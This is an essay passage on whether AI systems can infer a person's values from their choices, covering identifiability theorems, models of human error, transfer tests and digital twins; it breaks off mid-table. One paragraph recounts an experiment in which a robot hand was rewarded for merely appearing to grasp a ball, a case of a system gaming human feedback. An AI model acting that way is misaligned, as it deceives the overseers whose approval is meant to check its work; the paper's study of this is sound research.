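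Mindermann and Armstrong offer this last part, the weakest step in their argument, as a conjecture. The sensible account of her wants and biases is complicated, but so is human behaviour, and that account might turn out to be the shortest way to generate it. The argument also seems to undermine ordinary science. Someone could write the whole history of the universe into its "laws" and leave the starting conditions empty, and by the same reasoning this would be almost as simple as the shortest statement of the real physics. Most people still expect a preference for simplicity to find the real laws eventually.

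This is a good reason to doubt that the sensible pair is much longer than its rivals, but a weaker reason to think that simplicity would pick it out. The sensible pair would have to be the shortest of many pairs of nearly the same length, including its own mirror image. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that builders need what they call normative assumptions, assumptions about what people want or how they plan that no observation of behaviour could supply.

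### The usual assumption about mistakes

Most work on learning rewards fixes the planner in advance. The simplest choice is to assume that people always act optimally, but then every slip counts as something the person wanted. A more forgiving assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people usually choose good actions and sometimes choose worse ones. Skalse and Abate give the formula:

P(a in situation s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, a′))

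Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible. The denominator sums over all the actions a′ available in that situation. The positive number β controls how reliably the person chooses better actions. If a doctor is choosing between two treatments and one is better by 1 point, she picks the better one 73% of the time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 3. With two options and β = 1, this is the same formula that reward models use to turn scores into preferences.

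Given this assumption, choices reveal values:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = (1/β) × ln(P(a) / P(b))

Under the assumed formula, if the doctor prescribes treatment A nine times as often as B to patients of the same kind, A is worth 2.2/β points more to her. The formula also rules out doctors who consistently choose against their own values and doctors who want nothing but have fixed habits. Because β is positive, people choose most often what they value most, and someone who wanted nothing would choose at random. But the builder introduced these restrictions by choosing the formula and did not learn them from the doctor's prescriptions. Builders who assume a different formula can learn different values from the same choices.

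Boltzmann rationality doesn't help with the charity director's gamble. Both value functions still give identical predictions for every choice she has faced, so how often she chose each option can't distinguish them.

The formula also misdescribes many human errors. It assumes that mistakes are random and that people make worse mistakes less often. The tired rheumatologist makes the same mistake every afternoon, so someone who applied the formula to her record would conclude that she cares less about treating the patients she sees late in the day. Mindermann and Armstrong report that noisy rationality explains human behaviour better than perfect rationality on various data sets, but that repeated errors of this kind make it less accurate.

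### Good predictions from a wrong model

A model of a person is misspecified when none of the candidates its builder considers is true of that person. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a curve. If the curve is y = x², the best line through points spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1 is roughly y = x − 0.17, which stays within about 0.17 of the curve there. The best line through points between x = 2 and x = 3 is roughly y = 5x − 6.17, which fits that range equally closely. At x = 10, the two lines predict 9.8 and 43.8, but the true value is 100.

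Unlike overfitting, in which a model picks up chance patterns because it has too few examples, this problem doesn't go away with more data. A million more points between 0 and 1 would only make the builder more confident in the wrong line.

The problem gets worse when the builder cares about a latent, or hidden, variable, which is a quantity that never appears directly in the data, such as a person's values. Steinhardt describes a model that infers what people like to drink from what they buy, without any information about the weather. People want cold drinks on warm days. The model might attribute this to some other feature that correlates with warm weather, or it might treat the variation as noise and infer that people don't much mind what they drink. The quantity labelled "utility" in the model may therefore not be the buyer's actual utility.

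Steinhardt and Evans give an example from inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but it must also capture how each task serves the goal, and a few errors would bring it below 99. Builders who keep whichever model predicts best would then keep the one with the wrong values. That model will fail badly if a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts that the person will carry on with the boring work.

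Real life may offer more clues than this, and Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect those clues to help, but not safe to rely on them. Someone who studies for an exam chooses topics and skips chapters in ways that make sense only because there is an exam, so a model that includes the exam should predict those choices better. As a counterexample, they note that linguists expected models with grammatical structure to predict the next word better than models that treat a sentence as a plain sequence, but for a long time the plain models predicted better.

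They also ran an experiment with a simulated procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. One model treats her as rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, because a rational person who cared would have started at once. When she finishes, the model attributes the whole episode to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. Another model allows that Alice may give extra weight to immediate unpleasantness, as procrastinators do, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

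In Alice's case, a better theory of her mistakes fixed the problem. Steinhardt suggests a more general approach, judging a model by how well it would predict behavior in many different situations, including ones that never happen. This test would expose the straight line and the lover of boring work as poor models. But Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, for whom the test fails. Bob would keep smoking in almost any circumstances, even if a perfect treatment for addiction existed, perhaps because he is convinced he would start again. A model in which Bob values smoking therefore predicts his behavior correctly in nearly all of these situations, yet most people would still say he is addicted and wouldn't want an AI assistant to offer him cigarettes.

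A commenter on Steinhardt's essay objected that a capable AI would notice that a straight line didn't fit the curve and try other kinds of model until one did. This seems right about curves, and probably about much of human behaviour too. But a model that allows for more kinds of human error also allows more ways of dividing a person's behaviour into wants and errors. A rigid theory of mistakes picks out one division, which may be wrong, but a theory flexible enough to describe the behaviour correctly can leave no way to tell from the data which division is right.

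Skalse and Abate show that a nearly correct theory can still lead to badly wrong values. For example, a builder has to assume a discount factor, which is how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate measure errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that two reward functions are almost unrelated. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the learned reward could be wrong by about 0.5 for some people. The same holds for small errors about how actions lead to outcomes.

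These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate don't show how common such people are. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which misspecified models produced large errors in the learned rewards, but the errors shrank as the models became more realistic.

### What can be recovered, and what it costs

Researchers have since found ways to limit the ambiguity or remove particular kinds of it, but each method depends on a further assumption about the person.

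Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept that several reward functions will fit the evidence, and they call the full set of these the feasible set. For each possible decision, they find the reward function in this set that would make it turn out worst. They then choose the decision whose worst case is least bad, and report how bad it could be. Most existing methods instead pick one reward function that fits, more or less arbitrarily, and act as if it were true.

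In one demonstration, a simulated person assigns values to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The method estimates how much this person prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true figure is 0.39, but six pieces of feedback leave every value between −0.62 and 1.02 possible. The method outputs the midpoint, 0.2, and guarantees an error of at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary value from the range could be off by as much as 1.64. The guarantee is valid but too weak to establish even which policy the person prefers, because the range includes both positive and negative values.

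In the charity director's case, the method's choice depends on which value functions are in the feasible set. If the set contains only her two value functions, choosing the certain option could fall short by 80 (when v(n) = n) and choosing the gamble could fall short by 18 (when there is a cap), so the method picks the gamble. A third function might match the others up to 20 but give −1,000 for a programme that helps 1,000 people, perhaps because she thinks large programmes ruin the communities they serve. If that function is added, the gamble could fall short by 120, so the method picks the certain option. Nothing in her record rules the third function in or out. The guarantee holds only if her true values are in the set, so someone has to decide which possibilities to include. It also requires the feedback to be correct. If the builder wrongly assumes that her choices were close to optimal,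 the set may leave out her real values.

Another approach is to ask a different kind of question. Some reward models estimate both how good a reply is on average, r, and how much raters' opinions of it vary, s. They assume that the opinions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is then:

P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

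Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons can't identify the averages r and spreads s. Adding the same number to every r, or multiplying every r and s by the same positive number, leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. For example, averages of 2 and 1 with spreads of 1 predict the same comparisons as averages of 20 and 10 with spreads of 10.

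Their remedy is to ask about each reply on its own as well, using two fixed standards, or anchors. The question is whether the reply is better than a low standard τ₁ and whether it is better than a higher standard τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of opinions above each standard, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve with those shares below them. Fang and colleagues prove that the two shares determine both unknowns:

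s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

For example, if the standards are at 0 and 1, and 84% of opinions put a reply above 0 and 50% put it above 1, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0. The spread is therefore about 1, and the average is 1.

The method usually improved accuracy, but not always. Among models trained on the MultiPref data set, one anchored version agreed with the preferred answer in 80.4% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 71.7% for a standard reward model. On a second benchmark, the same version scored 58.2% and the standard model 59.3%. The anchor labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so any bias in those judges would affect the results.

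The proof assumes that opinions follow a bell curve and that standards mean the same thing every time. It also covers only the kinds of replies found in the data. Anchor questions could establish how strongly the charity director feels about helping 15 people, which comparisons alone could not. But they would establish nothing about helping 1,000 people unless someone asked about programmes of that size.

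A third remedy deals with people who are mistaken about what they are judging. In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for appearing to grasp a ball, though sometimes the hand was only in front of it. Taken at face value, their approval in those cases means that they value having the hand in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting the approval as a response to what the evaluator believed had happened. If a builder knows that the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, the approval is evidence that the evaluator values grasping.

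In their mathematics, a person judges events by features, and the value of an event is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person cares about it. The feedback has the same form but uses the features that the person believes are present:

true value = Σ (actual strength of feature × value of feature)

feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

The builder solves the feedback equations for the values and puts them into the equation for true value, but some ambiguity can remain. Suppose the rheumatologist believes, in every case she reviews, that a drug has improved pain and mobility equally. If she gives 10 points for one unit of each, the values of pain relief and mobility must add up to 10, but pain relief could be worth 9 points or 1. One case in which she believes that only pain improved would determine both values. Lang and Forré prove more generally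 that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the person has believed in.

This requires the builder to know which features the person thinks in and what they believed each time. Lang and Forré admit this is unrealistic. They show that a broader belief model can be used in place of the true one if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true one allows. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems, but this proposal is still theoretical.

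The theorem also relies heavily on the assumption that values add up. If "number of people helped" is one feature and each additional person adds the same value, then helping 1,000 people is worth 50 times as much as helping 20, and the charity director should take the gamble. Applying the theorem to her existing record would give this answer, but only because the builder had already ruled out a cap on the total value.

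### How people manage to read one another

Many people find Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem hard to accept because they work out what others want all the time. A colleague who has watched the rheumatologist for a month can probably tell that she hates the insurer's paperwork and wants her patients to recover. She would agree, and the colleague could use this knowledge to predict what she does next. The colleague seems to have done what the theorem rules out.

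Mindermann and Armstrong accept that people do this, and that they often agree about who is being irrational. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. Armstrong later suggested that people share these assumptions because their brains are similar, so the faculty they use to guess at one another's wants gives similar answers. The rheumatologist uses much the same faculty on herself, with better access to her own thoughts, which is why she tends to agree with her colleague.

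On this view, the theorem is compatible with everyday experience. Nobody can infer wants from behaviour without assumptions, but people naturally make assumptions that work fairly well on other people. A program that only had to predict behaviour might not need those assumptions. The essay *Preferences as an instinctive stance* argues that people attribute preferences to find out what others want and satisfy it, which is a different purpose from predicting them more accurately.

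Builders could try to give a program the same assumptions. Judging what someone would want seems as simple as recognising a face, but both are very hard to write down as rules. Programs can learn some of it from examples. To build a clickbait filter, someone collects articles that people click on but don't really want to read, then adjusts the program until its results look right. Both steps rely on the builder's own sense of what readers want, and for ordinary articles and readers this is probably good enough.

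Armstrong expects the faculty to work much less well elsewhere. It varies somewhat between cultures. In one comparison, Americans tended to explain a person's behaviour by their character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. More importantly, the faculty works only in familiar kinds of situations, and it would become unreliable for people who had altered their own minds or merged with machines. A program that learned from the faculty's answers would have the same limit. The charity director's colleagues could make a decent guess about the gamble, since people often see colleagues take on a bigger decision than usual, but they have never seen a colleague think about a decision for a thousand years.

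## Does a model need a theory of the person in order to extrapolate?

The charity director's record does not show whether she would take a gamble on helping 1,000 people, but a program fitted to that record will usually give an answer. Suppose one builder assumes that she values helping n people at nᵃ, a kind of formula economists often use, and estimates a from her choices. Her choices involving up to 20 people give a = 1, so the formula values helping 1,000 people at 1,000 and predicts that she would take the gamble.

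Suppose another builder uses a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts programmes into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a programme helps more than 17 people, and predicts the average value of the recorded programmes in the group. A programme for 1,000 people falls into the same group as the largest ones on record. The forest therefore predicts a value slightly under 20 for it and ranks the certain option higher, as if her concern stopped increasing beyond a certain number of people.

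The first answer depends on an assumption about how the director's concern grows, and the second on how decision trees treat large numbers. A theory here means a stated account of why people choose as they do, with parts that should stay the same when circumstances change. The first builder has a thin theory and can explain what would have to be true of the director for the answer to be right. The second builder has made an equally strong assumption, probably without noticing.

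### The Lucas critique

The classic argument for theory is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists at the time predicted the effects of government policies with large sets of equations fitted to past data. Lucas pointed out that the patterns in those data depended partly on what people expected the government to do. A new policy changes what people expect, so it can change the patterns that economists used to predict its effects.

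The usual example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment falls when prices rise faster than people expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

When people expect 2% inflation, unemployment is 5% in years with 2% inflation and 4% in years with 4% inflation. An economist who looks only at inflation and unemployment will fit the line "unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation", and might advise the government to hold inflation at 6% to bring unemployment down to 3%. But people will come to expect 6%, and unemployment will return to 5%. The fitted line was right about every year on record but fails under the new policy. The full equation still works because it includes the reason for the pattern, which is that unemployment falls when inflation is higher than people expect.

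The same thing can happen with the rheumatologist. Suppose she avoids the stronger drug for patients of one insurer because that insurer requires a long form. A formula that includes the insurer will keep predicting the weaker drug for these patients after the insurer abolishes the form. A model that includes the effort of filling in the form could predict the change, because that effort can be set to zero. But someone has to know that the form was her reason before they can build that model, which may mean asking her or comparing her with doctors who never had to fill it in.

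Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that a change of policy doesn't affect, such as people's tastes. This is reasonable for a change of tax rate, but less so for someone who reflects for many years, because their tastes may change. The critique also doesn't show that a model with a theory will do better in practice, since the theory may be wrong.

### Measuring how well models transfer

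Liang describes a way to measure this, and a group of economists tried it on choices about risk. They gathered data on 44 groups of participants from 14 earlier papers, and 30 of the groups came from a single study across many countries. Each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers. Every answer was a certainty equivalent, the sure sum of money that a participant considered as good as a particular lottery. For example, a participant who considered a 50% chance of $10 as good as a sure $3 would answer $3.

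The economists treated each group as a separate domain. They fitted a model to one domain, used it to predict the answers in another, and called the size of its mistakes the transfer error. With 44 domains, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to choose one for training and another for testing.

They compared two theories with two black boxes, which are methods that predict without offering an explanation people can follow. The simpler theory was expected utility, in which a person gives each sum of money a value and weights it by its probability. A single number describes how much the person dislikes risk. The other theory was cumulative prospect theory, in which people can also treat losses differently from gains and misjudge probabilities. A person treats a probability p as if it were:

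w(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, for example, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.1. The black boxes were a random forest and kernel regression, which bases its prediction for a lottery mainly on similar lotteries in the training data.

When the economists trained and tested within one domain, both black-box models predicted better than both theories in 38 of the 44 domains. The margins were fairly small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger.

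The order reversed when they moved to new domains. For each method they worked out a forecast interval, a range that should contain the transfer error the next time someone carries a fitted model to a new domain. The ends of the range are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 1,892 observed errors. This would cover 90% of cases if the new domain were already among the 44. Because it isn't, the guarantee is a little weaker:

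chance that the new error falls in the range ≥ 2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1

Here n is the number of domains (44), r is the number used for training (1) and τ is the upper percentile (0.95), which gives 81%. The upper ends of the black boxes' ranges were about twice as high as those of the theories. The ranges overlapped, so the theories did not always do better. The random forest did much worse than prospect theory in some transfers and rarely did much better. When the economists trained the models on three domains instead of one, the gap narrowed.

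To find out why, the economists used only the 30 groups from the study across countries, nearly all of which answered questions about the same 27 lotteries. The ranges for transfer error were then indistinguishable. So the theories had no visible advantage when the people changed but the questions stayed the same. Their advantage appeared when the lotteries changed, which is when a model has to extrapolate.

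A small example shows how this works. Suppose the only training answer is that a 50% chance of $10 is worth $3. Expected utility with value zᵃ fits this perfectly if a is about 0.58, because half of 10^0.58 is about 3^0.58. A decision tree also fits it perfectly by predicting $3 for everything. If a second group values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. Now take a lottery with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, which people value at $11. Expected utility gives:

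(0.1 × 20^0.58 + 0.9 × 10^0.58)^(1/0.58) ≈ $10.90

The tree still predicts $3, although the worst possible outcome is $10. The theory needed only one answer about one lottery because it links what people do with one lottery to what they do with others.

The real data had the same pattern. In three of the domains, every lottery offered the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. By a simple rule for forecasting the results, the random forest's error would be about 5.5 times prospect theory's when the models were trained on one of these domains, and about 1.4 times otherwise. The charity director's record is narrow in a similar way.

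A theory should help a model of the rheumatologist if she stays the same and faces a new kind of question, because she is then like a participant who gets a new lottery. It may not help if she changes while she reflects. Her later self is more like a new group facing the old lotteries, where the theories did no better than the black boxes. A theory of risky choice would need to be combined with a theory of how people change their minds, which this comparison did not test.

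The guarantee also assumes that the new domain comes from the same source as the old ones. The economists worked out what happens if this is only roughly true, so that the new source could be up to Γ times more or less likely to produce any given domain. The chance that the error stays below the upper limit is then at least:

τ(n − r)/(n + Γ²)

With their 44 domains, this is 91% when Γ = 1, 77% when Γ = 3 and 28% when Γ = 10. Prospect theory had the lower worst-case limit at every value of Γ they assumed, but the limits soon guarantee little as Γ rises. A similar guarantee for predictions of what a person would conclude after long reflection would require a collection of earlier cases in which models' predictions of such conclusions had been checked.

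Liang cites one other study, on conditional cash transfers, which are payments to families that meet certain conditions. Gechter and colleagues found that structural models, which include an economic theory of behaviour, recommended better policies in new contexts than black boxes did. Liang cautions that researchers still need to establish how broadly the result applies. Both comparisons concern groups of people and fairly concrete economic decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about one person's views on end-of-life care.

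### Theories that succeed too easily

A theory can fit the data well because it is right or because it could have fitted almost anything. Liang describes a way to tell these apart. Researchers generate random patterns of behaviour and measure how closely the theory can match them. A score of 0 means the theory can match every pattern, and a score of 1 means it does no better than a crude baseline such as predicting a constant. For lotteries with two prizes, a popular version of prospect theory scored only 0.28. Its good fit to answers about such lotteries is therefore weak evidence that it describes how people think. The theory rules out more when lotteries have more prizes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence.

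This also suggests that prospect theory transferred well because it applies the same few numbers to every lottery, as in the $10 example, and not simply because it is less flexible than a random forest. For lotteries with two prizes, it is nearly as flexible.

A theory can also look good because of the cases researchers chose to test. In one simple theory of games, each player assumes that the opponent is equally likely to make any move and picks the best reply. The theory predicted existing laboratory data very well. Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to recognise games where it would probably fail, generated new games of that kind and observed how people played them. The theory predicted these games poorly, though people's behaviour followed consistent patterns that a different theory explained better.

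In related work, they looked at games where a machine-learning model was right and the theory was wrong. People in those games seemed to be avoiding risk. With risk aversion added, the theory predicted as well as the machine-learning model, and it continued to predict well in new games. A builder could similarly search for invented patients whom the rheumatologist's formula probably gets wrong and ask her about them. This would improve a theory of her choices, but only for patients she can be asked about.

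### Adding theory to machine learning

Builders can combine a theory of the person with a black-box model. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a competition to predict choices between lotteries. Competitors could train their models on 210 choice problems and then had to predict how often people would pick each option in 60 others.

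Many of the entries drew on BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools"), a theory that assumes people are sensitive to the average payoff of each option and to how likely they are to regret the choice. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) explains that BEAST treats a choice as the result of partly biased mental sampling, in which people imagine a few possible outcomes. Unlike prospect theory, it allows for people who don't fully understand or believe what the experimenter tells them about the odds.

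The winning entry gave a machine-learning algorithm the features of each problem, the ingredients of BEAST and the prediction of BEAST itself. Plonsky and colleagues measured success by asking how many people's choices someone would need to observe before the observed average predicted the next person better than the model did:

| Entry | Rank out of 20 | People needed to match it |
| --- | --- | --- |
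| Theory with machine learning | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best entry with theory only | 2 | 22.7 |
| Only entry with no behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

Most of the predictive accuracy here came from the theory, and the difference between the first two entries was not statistically significant. With only 210 training problems, a purely data-driven method was at a disadvantage. The 60 test problems also came from the same space of problems as the training set, so a good score required little extrapolation.

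The choice of theory mattered a great deal. On choices where participants knew the odds and got no feedback, BEAST scored about 15 on the same measure, while the best version of prospect theory scored about 7. Prospect theory was the more successful one in the transfer study, and a variant of it performed best in another large comparison of models. Researchers who agree that a model needs a theory still have to decide which one, and they haven't settled this even for simple lotteries.

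In a later version of the work, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) test transfer more directly. They report that the winning hybrid, now called BEAST-GB, predicts choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also generalises well to experimental contexts it has not seen, and better than carrying results over directly from one experiment to another. The theory helped even where it predicted poorly on its own. This is the best evidence here that a hybrid can combine the accuracy of machine learning with a theory's ability to generalise to new settings. However, the evidence is still limited to choices between lotteries, and entrants in the main track of the original competition predicted the average choice of a population rather than the choice of a particular person.

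Builders can add theory in other ways. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* uses language models, and its methods include first training a model on 20,000 artificial choices labelled by BEAST and writing prompts that give the model a personality based on the theory. A builder can also fix the overall form of a theory and let a neural network learn the details. Prospect theory, for instance, has one function that turns money into value and another that turns probabilities into weights, and a network can learn the shape of both from data. According to Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, a network with the right assumptions built in can match an unconstrained one after seeing less data. The version of prospect theory that did so had to let people's loss aversion and treatment of probabilities vary with context.

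The data for that comparison came from choices13k, an online dataset with more than 13,000 choice problems. Other researchers later tested whether networks trained on this dataset could predict choices in smaller laboratory studies, and vice versa. A network fitted to laboratory choices typically mispredicted the share of people choosing an option by about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems and about 17 on the online ones. Networks trained on the much larger online dataset didn't reliably predict laboratory choices well either.

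The online participants' choices were closer to an even split, even when one gamble was plainly better than the other. The researchers suspected that many participants weren't paying much attention, so they extended the laboratory network by assuming that some people guess and the rest choose as the network predicts but with more noise. The extended network accounted for more than half of the difference between the datasets and predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not been trained on them.

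In this case the useful theory was about mistakes, and it also changes what the data suggest about values. Carelessness could explain why the online participants chose differently from the laboratory participants even if both groups wanted the same thing. A model builder who took the online choices at face value might instead conclude that the online participants cared less about money.

Reichman and colleagues argue that extracting a theory from an accurate black box can be computationally intractable. Suppose a doctor follows a simple rule and prescribes a drug whenever a patient has at least a certain number of signs from a short list. Finding a list and a threshold that fit all of the doctor's decisions is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. But it is easy to find a weighted sum of all the signs, with weights such as 0.37 and 1.82, that fits the decisions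 equally well. The weighted sum predicts new decisions of the same kind accurately, but it doesn't reveal which signs the doctor looks for.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present Centaur, the largest attempt to predict human choices without a theory of each task. They translated 160 psychology experiments into text, including what each participant saw and did. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. They then trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, keeping its original parameters fixed and adding new ones equal to 0.15% of the total.

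Their tests moved further and further from the training data. The first used new participants in familiar experiments. The next changed the story around a task. Psych-101 includes an experiment in which spaceships fly to planets in search of treasure, and they tested Centaur on a version with magic carpets. They also changed a task's structure, from choosing between two options with unknown payoffs to choosing among three. Finally, they tested an entirely new domain with logical reasoning questions based on the US law school admission test. They had left all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data.

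The table gives the typical probability each model assigned to what a participant did. (These are geometric means, calculated from the average log-likelihoods that Binz and colleagues report.) The last column is for models that psychologists designed for the particular task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
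| Changed story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Changed structure | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| New domain | 19% | 15% | no comparison |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also did well on six further kinds of experiment outside its training data, including moral decisions and economic games. The result for the changed structure is the hardest to reconcile with the view that theories extrapolate better. The psychologists' model barely beat the 33% expected from random guessing among three options, while Centaur did about as well as on familiar tasks.

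Some of these tests required little extrapolation. Psych-101 has no experiments of this kind with three options, but it has some with two and some with more than three, so the new task lay between familiar ones. The logical reasoning test was less like the training experiments. The extra training helped there, but Centaur still gave a typical answer a probability of only 19%. Binz and colleagues didn't compare Centaur with a specialised model on this test because it was unclear how to build one from unrelated training data.

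These results are compatible with the transfer study, where black-box models did badly after training on a single narrow domain and the gap shrank when they were trained on three. Centaur was trained on 160 experiments, on top of what Llama had already learned from text. With data that broad, many new tasks resemble something in the training data, so a theory is less necessary to connect them. A record of one person is unlikely ever to be as broad. A digital twin can draw on what a language model has learned about other people, but that helps only where the person resembles them.

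### What Centaur's critics found

Binz and colleagues say Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". Critics can test so broad a claim with unusual experiments. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur hasn't been put through severe tests, which a wrong model would probably fail. They also object that it lacks the most basic limits of human thinking. In their tests, no human could match its digit recall or its reaction times.

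Binz and colleagues had evidence that Centaur captures something about reaction times. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose, and Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took. A model that included this uncertainty explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for one based on the psychologists' models. But the participants were real people doing ordinary experiments, who never respond faster than their nerves and muscles allow. Centaur could therefore learn how their response times vary without learning that this limit exists.

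Researchers at Zhejiang University instead replaced the task description with a prompt that said only to choose option A. A person who understood this would choose A every time, but Centaur kept giving the same answers as before. This suggests that it had sometimes learned which answers tend to be right in these experiments, or picked up some other clue in the text, and made little use of the instructions. As with the rheumatologist, who might be following good arguments or just senior colleagues, we can tell which explanation is right only when the situation changes.

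Another difficulty is that, in the main tests, Centaur is given the participant's real choices up to the one it has to predict. If it gets one choice wrong, the correct one still appears in the text before the next prediction. When researchers use it to simulate a participant, it has to continue from its own answers, so a mistake can affect every later answer.

Binz and colleagues regard this as a much stronger test, and Centaur passed it in the experiments they chose. In a task about exploring two options, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored in a similar way. In another task, its simulated participants varied in how they learned, as real ones do. But others who ran Centaur as a simulated participant found that it failed to reproduce human behaviour. The findings may differ because each group examined different experiments and features of behaviour,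 but a good score at predicting the next choice doesn't guarantee a realistic simulation.

This matters more for extrapolating a person's judgement than for most uses of Centaur. A program can predict the rheumatologist's next prescription from her last hundred, but to work out what she would conclude after years of thought, it has to generate every intermediate step without any of her real steps to correct its own against.

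Bowers and colleagues also argue that predicting behavior successfully is not the same as explaining it, and that Centaur would add little to psychology even if it behaved like a person in every test. This is a serious objection for psychologists, whose main aim is to explain how people think, but someone who only wants to know what a participant will do next has less reason to care. The unrealistic memory and the ignored instructions are a problem for both, because they are wrong predictions.

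### Can prediction succeed without a mechanism?

The strongest example on the other side is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned from proteins whose shapes researchers had measured, and it doesn't simulate the physical steps by which a protein folds. Biologists rely on its predictions for proteins whose shapes nobody has measured. If AlphaFold can predict these shapes without a theory of folding, perhaps a model with enough data could predict a person's future decisions from their record without a theory of the person.

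This seems plausible for some decisions. Anyone can check what the rheumatologist prescribes next week, just as a laboratory can measure a protein. Centaur's results suggest that a model trained on broad data can predict such decisions in tasks fairly different from those it was trained on, and better models will probably extrapolate further.

The comparison is weaker for decisions in new circumstances, for the reason Lucas gave. A protein folds the same way whether or not anyone has predicted its shape, but the rheumatologist may behave differently once an insurer changes its rules or a colleague shows her the model's prediction. A model trained on how people respond to such changes could allow for some of this, but its builders would need some idea of which kinds of change matter, and data on those kinds.

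For values, the comparison with AlphaFold fails at an earlier step, because nobody has a set of people paired with their measured values. AlphaFold's training examples pair each sequence with a measured shape, the thing it predicts. The available records of people pair situations with choices, including careless and tired ones. If the charity director turned down the gamble on 1,000 people, a perfect predictor could have predicted it. But to decide whether she refused because she cares less about each additional person or because a 90% chance of failure frightened her, the model's builder needs an account of which influences on her choice express what she wants and which get in the way.

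## How well do current models predict a particular person on new questions?

Researchers can't check a model against a direct measurement of a person's values, but they can easily collect the person's answers to questions. They can ask a person and that person's digital twin the same new question and see whether the answers match. The first large tests of this kind were encouraging, though their results need careful interpretation.

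### Two encouraging studies

After the two-hour interviews, Park and colleagues gave their 1,052 participants part of the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey on topics such as religion, family and confidence in institutions. Participants also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The twins had to predict the participants' first set of answers.

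Two sets of results from this study circulate. The first version of the paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported that twins built from interviews and run on GPT-4o, an older model, matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. In the latest version, twins built from both interviews and surveys and run on Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, matched 72.8% of participants' answers, while participants matched 79.5% of their own. The 85% is a ratio of two match rates, so it isn't directly comparable to the 72.8%.

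(Three of the authors have since founded a company that develops simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before that, but the revisions came afterwards.)

The second study, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), surveyed 2,058 US adults for an average of 2.4 hours each over four waves. The last wave repeated 88 earlier questions, which the participants' digital twins answered with 71.7% accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reports this as 87.7% of the human retest accuracy.

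### The test-retest ceiling

People don't always give the same answer twice. They misread a question, change their minds or never had a firm view, so it seems unfair to expect a twin to match every answer. The usual remedy is to divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means the twin matches the person's answers as well as the person does when asked again two weeks later.

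The ratio makes twins look better than they are, because a prediction that ignores the person already scores well. The table shows this for the latest version of Park and colleagues' study. (The last column divides one average by another, so it may differ slightly from a ratio worked out person by person.)

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Share of the retest figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
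| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
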